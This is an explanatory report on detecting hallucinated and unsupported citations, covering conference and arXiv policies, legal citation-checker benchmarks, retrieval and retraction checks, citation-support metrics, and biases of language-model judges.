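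Under its policy on machine-written papers, ICLR had said it would treat hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics. It received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and ran an automated checker that extracted the references and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) describes the checker's false-positive rate as "significant". For example, the checker flagged works whose titles had been translated into English by the authors citing them. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers, therefore reviewed the flags first, and the programme chairs then checked every flagged reference. At least three people reviewed each affected paper. ICLR rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations without completing their review (desk rejection) and let authors appeal. ICLR doesn't say how many flags the checker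 raised or how many were wrong, so nobody outside ICLR can calculate the checker's precision.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) applied its check later, with worse consequences for authors. During final checks on papers already accepted for its 2026 conference, it found more than 100 that cited non-existent literature. Human experts reviewed every automated flag before ACL rejected the papers, and some authors may already have booked travel by then. ACL later decided that these papers must go through the normal resubmission process, and its statement describes no appeal.

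The preprint server arXiv goes further and penalises authors. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked a language model's output. According to 404 Media, his examples included hallucinated references and a chatbot's leftover comments to the user. He added that after the ban, authors would need each paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which the peer-review condition applies in "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically ends after three such papers.

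An algorithm flags suspect submissions to arXiv, and readers can report others. CERN Courier reports that arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed, so one person's unchecked reference can get several people banned for a year. Authors can appeal, according to Analytics Insight. Integrity specialists quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Sigurðsson said that the growing number of submissions held for review was already straining staff and volunteers.

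In court, a fabricated citation can affect the outcome of a case. Liu and colleagues combined their own search with public datasets and identified more than 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations. American courts have responded with fines, other sanctions and dismissals, and some require disclosure of AI use. In *Mid Central Operating Engineers v. HoosierVac* (2025), an Indiana federal court concluded that lighter sanctions had not deterred lawyers. When the person filing a document doesn't check it, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to.

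### A benchmark for legal citation checkers

To test whether AI agents could take over some of this work, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and inserted errors into half of them. Language models wrote the other 300 texts, which summarize what a court had decided, and the team checked these by hand against Westlaw, a commercial legal database. Of the 4,499 citations in the benchmark, 1,107 were bad.

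The citations had five kinds of errors. Some matched no case, and others paired one case's name with another's volume and page. Some gave the right case but the wrong page for the quoted passage (the pincite). The rest misquoted a word or two or misrepresented what the court decided.

Five models worked as agents on the 390 test texts, with up to 30 steps per text. They could search the web and CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, and read the opinions they found. The team also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, with the model Opus 4.8.

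| | Detection rate | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 caught every non-existent case and every mismatched name, but only 52.8% of the wrong pincites. Many free copies of opinions have no page numbers, so even an agent with a capable model often can't check a pincite. Claude Code missed more errors than GPT-5 but raised far fewer false alarms. The two also ran in different software, so the models alone don't explain the gap.

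These precision figures would be much lower in ordinary use, where bad citations are rarer than in the benchmark, which has about one in four. As a rough estimate, if each flagged passage counts as one citation and only 2% of citations are bad, GPT-5's precision falls to around 4% and Claude Code's to around 17%. The scores may also favour GPT-5 slightly, because the team inspected its apparent false alarms, found that some were typing errors by the original lawyers, and corrected the gold labels. The team describes no such review for the other models.

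The benchmark is most informative about what an agent should do when a database has no record of a citation. CourtListener's lookup failed for 2,854 of the 27,949 distinct citations in the original briefs, so a verifier that treated every failed lookup as a fabrication would have a false-positive rate of about 10%. If 2% of citations were fabricated, only about one flag in six would be right, even if the verifier caught every fabrication.

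The test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 by other means and left 33 undecided.

One of the 40 was *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished 2006 order from a South Carolina federal court. When GPT-5 looked up its Westlaw number in CourtListener, the database returned "not found". The agent marked the citation as pending and searched the web, where it found a document from a Pennsylvania federal case that cited the same order under the same number. A later search of Google Scholar found nothing. The agent reasoned that this was expected for an unpublished order available only on Westlaw, and accepted the citation.

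The answer was right, but the evidence for it was weaker than it looks. Someone else's document can cite a work that doesn't exist, which is why CiteAudit's judge may not accept such citations as evidence. The Pennsylvania case dates from 2014, when a chatbot could not have invented the order. The same inference would be much riskier for a citation that appears only in documents from the past three years.

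Persistent searching also uses up steps. GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the test texts, and on 39.7% it looked up the same citation more than once. In the three error categories the team examined, running out of steps caused 36.7% of GPT-5's misses. A better rule would be to try a different kind of source after a failed lookup, then abstain if that fails too.

Testing a checker only on documents known to contain fabrications shows little about how often it raises false alarms. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announces a free checker that takes about eight minutes per document. The team tested it on 26 court filings, all containing falsified citations, and the announcement gives no error rates.

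### Whether a wrong detail makes a reference hallucinated

Precision also depends on what counts as a bad reference, and the institutions that punish authors define this differently. ACL's statement covers works that do not exist. ICLR also counted references with "egregiously incorrect" bibliographic details. Russinovich and colleagues count non-existent works and substantially wrong author lists, but not a wrong year or venue. Spinellis (2026), in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, uses a much broader definition, which includes real sources that don't support the claim.

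A case in a *Nature* feature (2026) falls between these definitions. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a citation with a title similar to that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The citation listed *Nature* as the journal, although he had never formally published the work, and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint. Cabanac suspected that an AI had hallucinated the citation. Someone applying ACL's wording could argue either that the preprint exists or that the cited *Nature* article does not.

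People and databases, as well as language models, get the details of references wrong. One pre-ChatGPT brief in the legal benchmark cites volume 216 of a law report instead of 276, which looks just like an invented citation to a verifier. Tay found minor errors, mostly in the year or journal, in 14 of the 93 references that the checker matched confidently, and attributed them to different versions of the same work. An author who copies a record with such an error makes a mistake that doesn't involve a language model. People who favour a broad definition can still point out that a reader who follows a wrong DOI won't find the work, and that several wrong details together suggest that nobody opened it.

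Spinellis quotes a colleague who regards hallucinated references as "very much typos" that don't change a paper's conclusions. He takes this as a sign that many citations are there for show, and proposes that journals and conferences require fewer of them. The colleague's argument works for a wrong page number, but it is much less convincing when a paper's only evidence is an invented study.

A broad definition of a fabricated reference burdens honest authors, especially those who cite translated works or rely on poor catalogue records, and the people who must review the extra cases. A narrow definition leaves readers with references they can't follow and lets some careless authors go unflagged. The broad definition also makes a verifier look better without any change to the software, because some of its false alarms now count as correct detections.

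The two definitions can serve different purposes. Any wrong detail justifies asking for a correction, since responding takes the author only a few minutes. A penalty needs a stronger case. ACL's rule applies whether a person or a model invented the work, so the conference has to establish only that the work doesn't exist. arXiv also has to show that the authors failed to check a model's output, and a single wrong DOI isn't enough evidence of that.

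### Missed fabrications, false accusations and reviewers' time

How certain a reviewer should be before acting depends on the harm of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged reference is bad, *A* the harm of acting against a good one and *M* the harm of letting a bad one through. Acting does less expected harm than not acting when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, or

*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*).

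If a wrongful ban is nine times as harmful as a missed fabrication, a reviewer should be at least 90% sure before banning anyone. At every base rate up to 6.6% in the table above, both verifiers have a precision far below 90%. If the reviewer only opens a link in response to a flag, *A* is tiny and a precision of 3% may be enough.

Even poor flags can save a lot of work. Suppose 0.5% of 1,000 references are fabricated, and a person needs five minutes to check each reference. Checking them all takes 83 hours. Checking only the weaker verifier's flags takes 13 hours and finds four or five of the five fabrications. Checking only the stronger verifier's flags takes three and a half hours and almost always finds all five. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of the automated part at about four cents per paper in one large scan.

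Human review doesn't remove the base-rate problem entirely. Suppose a tired reviewer wrongly confirms just 2% of false flags. At a base rate of 0.5%, the weaker verifier raises 153 false flags per 1,000 references, so the reviewer confirms about three of them along with four or five true ones. Around 40% of the resulting accusations are false. ICLR's use of several reviewers lowers this risk, but it helps less if they all search the same databases and fail to find the same translated book. On appeal, an author who has the book can provide new evidence by sending a scan of its title page.

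## Fetching the text that a check needs

Once a verifier has confirmed that a reference is genuine, it has a title, a list of authors and perhaps a DOI, but no evidence for the claim. In the invented example of the trial by Moreau and Lind, the record doesn't include the number of falls. To test the sentence "Regular walking cuts falls among people over 70 by a third", the verifier has to find the passage that reports that number.

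Some failures in the steps between the record and the passage cause a false pass, in which the verifier accepts a claim that the source doesn't support. Others cause a false flag on a good citation, or leave the verifier too little text to decide, in which case it should abstain.

### From an identifier to a few passages

*RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a prototype that helps peer reviewers with this work. The prototype first looks for a paper in files that it or the user has already saved. It then tries archives such as arXiv, queries five scholarly services in turn and finally searches Google Scholar, stopping at the first valid PDF. Before using the PDF, it compares the title on the first page with the reference.

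Many tools then cut the text into chunks and rank them. In one of its two modes, RefVerifier uses overlapping chunks of three sentences, or five if the claim is about a cause or a prediction. It ranks the chunks separately by the keywords they share with the claim and by how similar their embeddings are to the claim's, then merges the two lists. A slower model, called a reranker, compares each of the top-ranked chunks with the claim and reorders them. The top three go to the model that judges the claim. In the other mode, which the team adopted, a single language model receives the whole paper, picks the passages and gives the verdict.

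### Paywalls and partial downloads

Mocan and colleagues tested RefVerifier's download step on 992 references from 23 randomly chosen papers, and it found a PDF for 57.6% of them. The share was 86% in both computer science and physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 references without a PDF, 231 had no free copy online and 77 had no identifier. The other 113 had a free copy that the program missed, but finding them all would have raised coverage to only 69%.

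A verifier should abstain when it has no text, but it can wrongly flag a claim as unsupported when it receives only part of a paper and treats it as the whole. Reviewers who tried RefVerifier reported that for some paywalled articles it had fetched only the free first pages, then returned "Not Supported" instead of warning that it couldn't reach the source. A CAPTCHA page could cause the same error.

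*DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher coverage, with full text for 80.8% of 412 cited papers. However, its program accepts any document of at least 1,500 characters, about the length of an abstract, unless it looks like a correction or a similar notice. The paper doesn't describe comparing the downloaded text with the reference, so the 80.8% may include fragments and wrong papers.

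Their test for abstracts is also loose, because a candidate's title needs to contain only 30% of the main words in the cited title. An article called "Sleep loss in hospital nurses" would be accepted as a match for the invented "Sleep loss and errors in hospital drug charts", since three of the six main words match. Fetching the wrong paper usually leads to a false flag or an abstention, but a paper on a similar topic can also produce a false pass.

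### An abstract in place of the paper

When the full text is missing, checks often use the abstract or a search engine's snippet instead. Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, measured how much abstracts leave out. They used dictyBase, a database about the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, whose curators write short statements about genes and cite a paper for each. With a language model's help, the team compared statements with the cited papers' abstracts in 1,857 pairs. The abstract supported the detailed statement in 44% of pairs and only its core in 35%. In the other 21%, it was insufficient.

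For example, one statement is that the messenger RNA of the gene *pkaC* peaks 20 hours into development. The cited abstract describes the study only in broad terms and doesn't mention that pattern. A verifier that has only the abstract should abstain. If it treats the missing detail as a contradiction, it will wrongly flag the statement.

DeepSciVerify saves effort by checking the abstract first and fetching the full text only if the abstract doesn't settle the claim. On 91 test claims, the abstract settled 61, and 57 of those verdicts were correct. For the remaining 30, passages from the full text led to 13 correct decisions and 7 wrong ones. The program left the other 10 undecided, which was correct for 9 of them. Some of the 7 wrong decisions may not be real errors, because the benchmark's labels describe what the abstract supports, so a verdict that is right about the full paper can still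 count as wrong.

### When the results qualify the abstract

Starting with the abstract is risky when the abstract leaves out an exception. Suppose Moreau and Lind's abstract reports that the walking group in their trial had a third fewer falls, and the results section contains this table. The two groups are the same size in each age band.

| Age | Falls, walking group | Falls, comparison group |
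|---|---|---|
| 71 to 79 | 48 | 100 |
| 80 and over | 52 | 50 |
| All | 100 | 150 |

Walking cut falls by a third overall, but people aged 80 and over fell about as often in either group. The numbers are too small to prove that walking doesn't help the oldest people, but the trial didn't find the benefit for them that is stated in the draft sentence. A verifier that reads only the abstract will pass the sentence.

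Fetching the full text may not be enough to catch this. The abstract and conclusion repeat the headline result in nearly the same words as the claim, so their chunks will rank highest. The paragraph on the oldest group might read "no difference in incident events at 80 and over", which shares few words with the claim. If the program passes only two chunks to the judge, both may contain the headline result. A second search for exceptions, using words such as "subgroup" or "no difference", would make the paragraph on the oldest group more likely to be included. Always sending the results section to the judge would also help.

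### The right paper but the wrong passage

Mocan and colleagues measured how often RefVerifier's top three passages included the one that human annotators had marked. The adopted mode succeeded 98% of the time with abstracts and for 68% of 65 citations with full papers. Ranking caused much of the difficulty, at least for the mode that uses chunks. Embeddings alone put the right passage in the top ten for 75% of citations but in the top three for only 52%. Adding a strong reranker raised the top-three figure to 69%.

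These misses make verdicts less accurate. The team gave four models 100 citations, once with the annotators' passages and once with the top three passages from RefVerifier's own search. Accuracy was 5 to 17 percentage points lower with the retrieved passages, depending on the model and its settings. At medium effort, GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy fell from 73% to 64%. When the right passage is missing, the verifier should abstain, but a nearby passage about something else can lead it to flag the citation wrongly.

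Rerankers can also place papers on the general topic above the one with the detail that matters. Wang and colleagues searched for a paper showing where in the cell the protein DymA is found. Keyword search ranked the right paper second, but a small reranker moved it to 60th. The paper it ranked first matched the query on the parts of the cell but not on DymA.

Cutting a paper into chunks can separate a sentence from the context needed to interpret it. If a chunk says "Falls were a third lower in this group" but the previous chunk named the group, the verifier can't identify the group and should abstain. If the previous chunk explained that the figure came from a pilot with 12 volunteers, the verifier may wrongly pass the claim. Overlapping chunks reduce this risk but don't remove it.

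Chunk size therefore needs to be reported. The main text of *DeepSciVerify* gives it as 5,000 tokens (word pieces), but an appendix gives it as 3,000 characters, which is several times smaller. The program gives the judge two chunks, so depending on which figure is correct, the judge received either much of a typical paper or about two pages of it.

### Whether models recognise insufficient text

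Retrieved text can be relevant to a claim without being enough to support or refute it. Sadeghi and colleagues gave four models 565 claims, each with an abstract. When the abstract couldn't settle the claim, GPT-5.4 recognised this in 81% of cases, GPT-4 in 74%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 56%. Claude gave 34% of these claims a false pass by answering "supports". GPT-5.4 made the opposite error, abstaining on 33% of the claims that the abstract did support.

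Systems have done far worse on other tests. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a fact-checking competition, scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *EgoPass-Bench* (2026), which uses video instead of text, includes 72 questions that the footage can't settle. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered "insufficient evidence" to three of them.

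Scores also depend on how a benchmark's makers build the undecidable cases, which is the subject of *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026). For example, it is easy to see that an article about clay soils can't support a claim about falls, but harder to notice that a trial counted falls only among people in their fifties.

A model can also fill the gap from parametric memory. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) re-examined 135 questions about Mexican financial regulation that a benchmark had classed as "covered" because the retrieved text was similar enough. For 35 of them, the text lacked at least one fact needed for the answer, and for 22 of those it lacked all the facts needed. Models still answered some correctly. In a support check, this produces a false pass even when the fact is correct, because the cited text doesn't contain it. A pipeline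 can reduce the risk by making the verifier quote the sentence it relies on and having an ordinary program search the source for that sentence.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a study by Setiawan in which instructing small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

### Other versions and changed pages

Free copies of paywalled articles are often preprints, whose numbers can differ from those in the published version. Suppose Moreau and Lind's preprint reported a quarter fewer falls and the journal article a third. If the draft cited the journal article and said a third, a verifier that fetched the preprint would falsely flag it. If the draft cited the journal article but said a quarter, the verifier would falsely pass it. Both errors can also occur when someone edits a web page after the author has cited it. The verifier can check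 the claim against an archived copy from around the date of the citation, and should abstain if there isn't one.

When an official text is corrected, the faulty version stays online. For example, the French version of a 2002 EU directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, and a correction changed this to two. A verifier that fetches the original will wrongly accept a claim that the period is one year.

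Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tested whether models can tell which version of a corrected passage applies. Five models saw the original and corrected passages side by side for 59 corrections. They chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, close to chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage had its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, those four were right 99–100% of the time.

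The labels made the task easy because the prompt also explained that one version came from a correction. A single AI model did nearly all of the study's classifying and judging, and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the tool the study used for measurement. Still, the gap is large enough to justify the simple precaution of having the retriever pass on the date and version with the text.

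### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for serious errors, misconduct and other reasons, but copies remain in circulation. The text of a retracted paper can still support a claim that cites it, so an ordinary support check can pass the claim without warning the reader.

Models seldom recall a retraction that the supplied text doesn't mention. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. The models failed to identify 82% to 88% of the papers as retracted. Their explanation was often just that the supplied text mentioned no retraction. They usually identified a paper as retracted when its title began with "RETRACTED:".

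AI research assistants with search tools also miss retractions. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, put five questions about each of 15 retracted papers to nine free tools between June and September 2025. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are built for research, didn't answer all five correctly for any paper. When asked for an overview of the topic, the tools included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

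Results also vary between tests of the same tool. MIT Technology Review reported, in an article reposted by beSpacific, that Ai2 ScholarQA cited 17 of 21 retracted papers without noting the retractions. But in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay found that ScholarQA flagged a widely publicised retraction, while Undermind and SciSpace summarised the retracted paper without a warning.

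Looking a paper up in a database is a much more reliable way to find out whether it has been retracted than relying on a model to notice. In MIT Technology Review's first test, Consensus cited 18 of 21 retracted papers. Two months later, after the company had added retraction data from several sources, it cited five, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Gracia checked 397 papers retracted at least two years earlier and found that OpenAlex marked 392 as retracted. More recent retractions may not be marked yet.

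A retraction warning can also get lost during retrieval. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a search in which Consensus showed no warning, although the publisher's page it linked to had a retraction banner. DeepSciVerify discards any full-text candidate that opens with words such as "retraction notice" and keeps searching, so it can throw away the notice and then accept the retracted paper.

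Citing a retracted paper is legitimate if the sentence discusses the retraction, and flagging every such citation would produce false flags. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that allows for this:

score = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without warning ÷ all citations used as support).

A report with 40 supporting citations, two of them retracted and unmarked, scores 0.95. Most reports will score close to 1 because retractions are rare, so the score is most informative on topics with many retracted papers.

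### How sciwrite-lint follows a citation

*sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes an open-source program that combines most of these steps. It runs a small language model, Qwen3 8B, on the writer's own computer, so the manuscript stays private. After confirming a reference, the program looks up its DOI in a local copy of Retraction Watch's database, which lists about 60,000 retractions.

The program then searches 14 open-access sources for the paper and accepts files from the user. It compares the title, authors' surnames, DOI and year in each download with the reference. A matching DOI alone isn't enough, because the reference may contain the wrong one.

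Another program splits the paper into sections, and sciwrite-lint uses embeddings to find those closest to each claim. The language model receives the claim and these sections. If its verdict is "not supported", sciwrite-lint extracts the most relevant sentences, locates them in the paper and repeats the check. It rechecks only negative verdicts, so this step can remove false flags but not false passes.

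Finally, sciwrite-lint looks up the cited paper's own references in OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar to check that they exist and that their details match, but it doesn't download them. Missing or retracted references lower the cited paper's reliability score. The score starts at 0.9 if the program has the paper's full text and 0.7 if it has only confirmed the paper's record, so a paper the program never opened can still look fairly reliable.

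The published evaluation provides little evidence of how well the program tests claims. Samsonau inserted 68 errors into 30 papers, and the program caught 67, or 98.5%. But all 68 were either broken cross-references within the manuscript or citation commands with no matching bibliography entry, and the program can find those without opening a cited paper. Samsonau gives no accuracy figure for the claim check and no measurement of what share of cited papers had full text available.

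In a full run, the program finished 27 of the 30 papers and produced 1,755 findings, of which 1,334 were references it couldn't find. Claude Sonnet judged 379 of the leading findings and classed 14% as correct, 60% as false alarms and 26% as uncertain. Samsonau has since replaced the title matching that caused many of the false alarms but reports no new rate. If many false alarms recur when the program checks a cited paper's bibliography, they will lower the scores of sound papers.

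### A record that lets someone repeat the check

*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed peer reviewers and found that they mainly wanted help finding and evaluating evidence, not full automation. A verdict of "supported" without the evidence is of little use to them. A useful record for the invented trial might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
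| Claim | Regular walking cuts falls among people over 70 by a third |
| Address | University repository copy, with its full web address and the article's DOI |
| Version | Accepted manuscript, not the journal's final text |
| Time | 12 October 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| Passage | Results, page 9, the table of falls by age, copied in full |
| Fingerprint | SHA-256 hash of the downloaded file |
| Retraction lookup | No entry in the database copy of 11 October 2026 |
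| Verifier | Model name and version, instructions and chunk settings |
| Verdict | Partly supported, with no reduction at 80 and over |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The hash lets another person confirm that they have the same document, even if copyright prevents the pipeline from sharing it. A new advertisement on a web page changes the page's hash, so the record also needs the passage itself.

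A check that abstains should also record why. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* separates cases where the judge abstained from cases where a validation rule overrode its verdict, since both appear as "insufficient evidence". DeepSciVerify logs where it tried to get each paper, which helps distinguish a failed download from a paper that doesn't address the claim. A person can fix a failed download by supplying the PDF, but a paper that doesn't address the claim calls for a different source or a weaker claim.

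## Deciding whether a source supports a claim

Once the verifier has the right passage, it needs a definition of support to compare the passage with the sentence that cites it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides an influential one, called "attributable to identified sources". A sentence *s* meets this standard if an ordinary reader of the passage *P* would accept, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

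A reader has to know what a sentence means before checking whether the source supports it. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until someone fills in who he was and when, as in "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The team's annotators judged whether each sentence was clear before they saw the source, because people who have the source tend to use it to fill gaps in a vague sentence.

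The source doesn't have to contain the claim word for word. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports the sentence about his age, even though the reader has to do the subtraction. But every part of a sentence has to follow from the source. The team told annotators to reject a sentence if it changed even a slight detail, left out important context or used misleading wording. Like any support check, the standard doesn't test whether the source is correct.

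### Splitting a sentence into claims

Suppose a draft cites the invented trial by Moreau and Lind for this sentence: "Regular walking cuts falls among people over 70 by a third and halves their hip fractures." The trial's participants were all over 70. It counted 100 falls in the walking group and 150 in a comparison group of the same size, but it didn't record fractures.

The verifier first splits the sentence into claims that can stand alone:

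- Regular walking cuts falls among people over 70 by a third.
- Regular walking halves hip fractures among people over 70.

The second claim has to include "among people over 70", because "their" no longer refers to anything once the two halves are separated. If the splitter drops those words, the verifier will test a broader claim than the one in the draft.

The verifier then pairs each claim with the closest passage in the source. For the first claim, this is the passage that gives the count of falls. For the second, it may be a paragraph on hip-strengthening exercises, because the search returns a passage even when none is relevant.

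Next, the verifier checks whether the source text in each pair entails the claim. A drop in falls from 150 to 100 is a reduction of one third, so the source supports the first claim. The paragraph on exercises doesn't give a number of fractures, so it doesn't support the second claim.

Finally, the verifier combines the verdicts. Under Rashkin and colleagues' standard, a sentence fails if any part of it is unsupported. If the verifier reports the separate verdicts as well as the overall one, the writing agent can keep the first half and either delete the second or look for a source on fractures.

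### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this kind of test into two scores for their benchmark, ALCE. Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if an entailment model finds that passage *P* entails statement *s*, and 0 if it doesn't. Let *C* be all the passages that *s* cites. Then

citation recall of *s* = φ(all passages in *C* joined together, *s*), or 0 if *s* cites nothing.

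Citation precision applies to each citation *c* separately. A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement alone and the others support it without its help:

φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark averages recall over the statements in an answer and precision over its citations. Citation precision is a score for the writing agent and is separate from the precision of a verifier's flags.

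When the sentence about falls and fractures cites only Moreau and Lind, its recall is 0. Suppose the writing agent adds a second study, which found that walking halves hip fractures among people over 70, and a review of walking and heart disease. The three sources together entail the sentence, so its recall rises to 1. The two studies are relevant, because removing either leaves half the sentence unsupported. The review is irrelevant, because the studies are enough without it. Two of the three citations are relevant, so the average citation precision is two thirds.

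The definition can wrongly class a source as irrelevant when it supports only part of a sentence. If the second study had reported both the falls and the fractures, Moreau and Lind would count as irrelevant, even though the trial supports half of the sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their comparison, the automatic scores matched human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

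The averages also depend on which words have citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in a novel spends in a coma. The answer has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice" (the book's title), which only repeat the question, and none on "three months". A score that averages over citations could be perfect even though the fact the user asked for has no citation.

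### Passages that almost support a claim

Many unsupported claims are close to what the source reports. Each row below pairs the same draft claim, "Regular walking cuts falls among people over 70 by a third", with a source passage invented for illustration.

| Passage in the source | Problem | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Falls were a quarter lower in the walking group." | Changed number | Contradicted |
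| "Among women over 70 in care homes, walking cut falls by a third." | Wider scope | Partly supported |
| "In our survey, people over 70 who walked daily reported a third fewer falls." | Correlation reported as cause | Not supported |
| "Regular walking did not cut falls among people over 70 by a third, as earlier work had suggested." | Same words, opposite meaning | Contradicted |

A verifier needs a rule for numbers, because writers legitimately round them. "A third" is a fair summary of 32.8% but not of 25%. The strict instruction about slight details doesn't define the cutoff between those two figures.

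The survey in the third row is harder to judge because its number, age group and activity all match the claim, and only the verb differs. People who are already unsteady may walk less, which would produce the same survey result even if walking prevented no falls. To catch this, the verifier has to identify "cuts" as a causal claim and check whether the study could establish cause.

In the last row, the passage shares nearly every word with the claim, so keyword search and embeddings will both rank it highly. That is useful because it is the right passage to read, but a verifier that relies on similarity will wrongly pass the claim. Contradiction and silence both score 0 under φ, but it helps to separate them because a contradicted claim probably needs changing, not just another source.

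Some claims need several sources together. If one article gives the number of falls in a town for 2024 and another gives the number for 2025, only the pair supports a claim about the change. Joining the passages, as ALCE does, allows for this, but it can also make an unsupported claim look supported. If one passage reports a third fewer falls in an unnamed group and the next describes a different trial of people over 70, a model that processes them as one text may accept the claim that falls dropped by a third among people over 70.

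How a verifier counts partial support can change which system ranks best. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare claims in reports from four commercial research agents with their cited sources. The model gave each claim 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. The published averages imply the following shares, to within about a percentage point.

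| Agent | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI's agent ranks first if only full support counts and last if partial support also counts. The judge scored each source separately, so if a claim needed two sources together, the judge could rate each source "partial" at best.

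### Entailment classifiers and language-model judges

Gao and colleagues computed φ with TRUE, an entailment classifier. Such a model is trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether the first entails the second. It takes a passage and a claim and returns a verdict. Entailment classifiers are small by current standards (TRUE has 11 billion parameters), return the same verdict each time they are given the same input, and can run on a team's own machine. They work best on short passages, and ALCE's are 100 words long. Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026) used a smaller classifier in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* and warn that it may struggle with long passages and indirect support.

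A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions. It can read a whole article, follow a rule about rounding, return a verdict of "partly supported" and quote the sentence it relied on. Its verdict can change with the wording of the instructions, and two judges can disagree about the same claim and source.

Breaking the judge's task into steps makes its mistakes easier to find. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025) had GPT-4o extract each cited statement, find the most relevant supporting passage on the cited page, and compare the two. It kept the output of each step so that a person could inspect it. In July 2025, 79% of the cited statements from OpenAI's research agent matched their sources, as did 73% of those from Google's. Four ordinary models with a search tool ranged from 31% (o3) to 74% (Claude Sonnet 4). Because the second step asks for a passage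 that supports the statement, the model may skip a later paragraph that qualifies it.

Google's agent scored 73% in this test but 55% for full support in Fan and colleagues' study. The two tests used different questions and gave their judges different instructions, so a support rate is hard to interpret without a description of the judge.

Researchers often check a judge against people. Fan and colleagues' judge differed from the average of three experts' scores by 0.29 points per report, on a scale two points wide. But they had adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores matched the experts' on the same 120 reports, so the difference would probably be larger on other reports. Averaging over a report also hides errors, because a wrong pass and a wrong flag cancel out. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes another safeguard, a rubric that limits the judge to specific factual criteria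 instead of an overall impression of quality.

### What sways a judge

In many pipelines, the same model writes the text and checks it. This is risky if judges favour their own output, and the evidence for that is mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge in a test on medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Knowing which model had written an answer changed the effect by only about 8%. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some self-preference remained even when judges marked answers against a list of specific criteria and the comparison allowed for how familiar the text was to the judge.

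*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. Its ten judges rated sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a set as the judge's own work raised its score and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of which model had chosen the set. The two results are compatible if judges respond both to labels and to familiar prose, because hiding the label removes only one of those cues.

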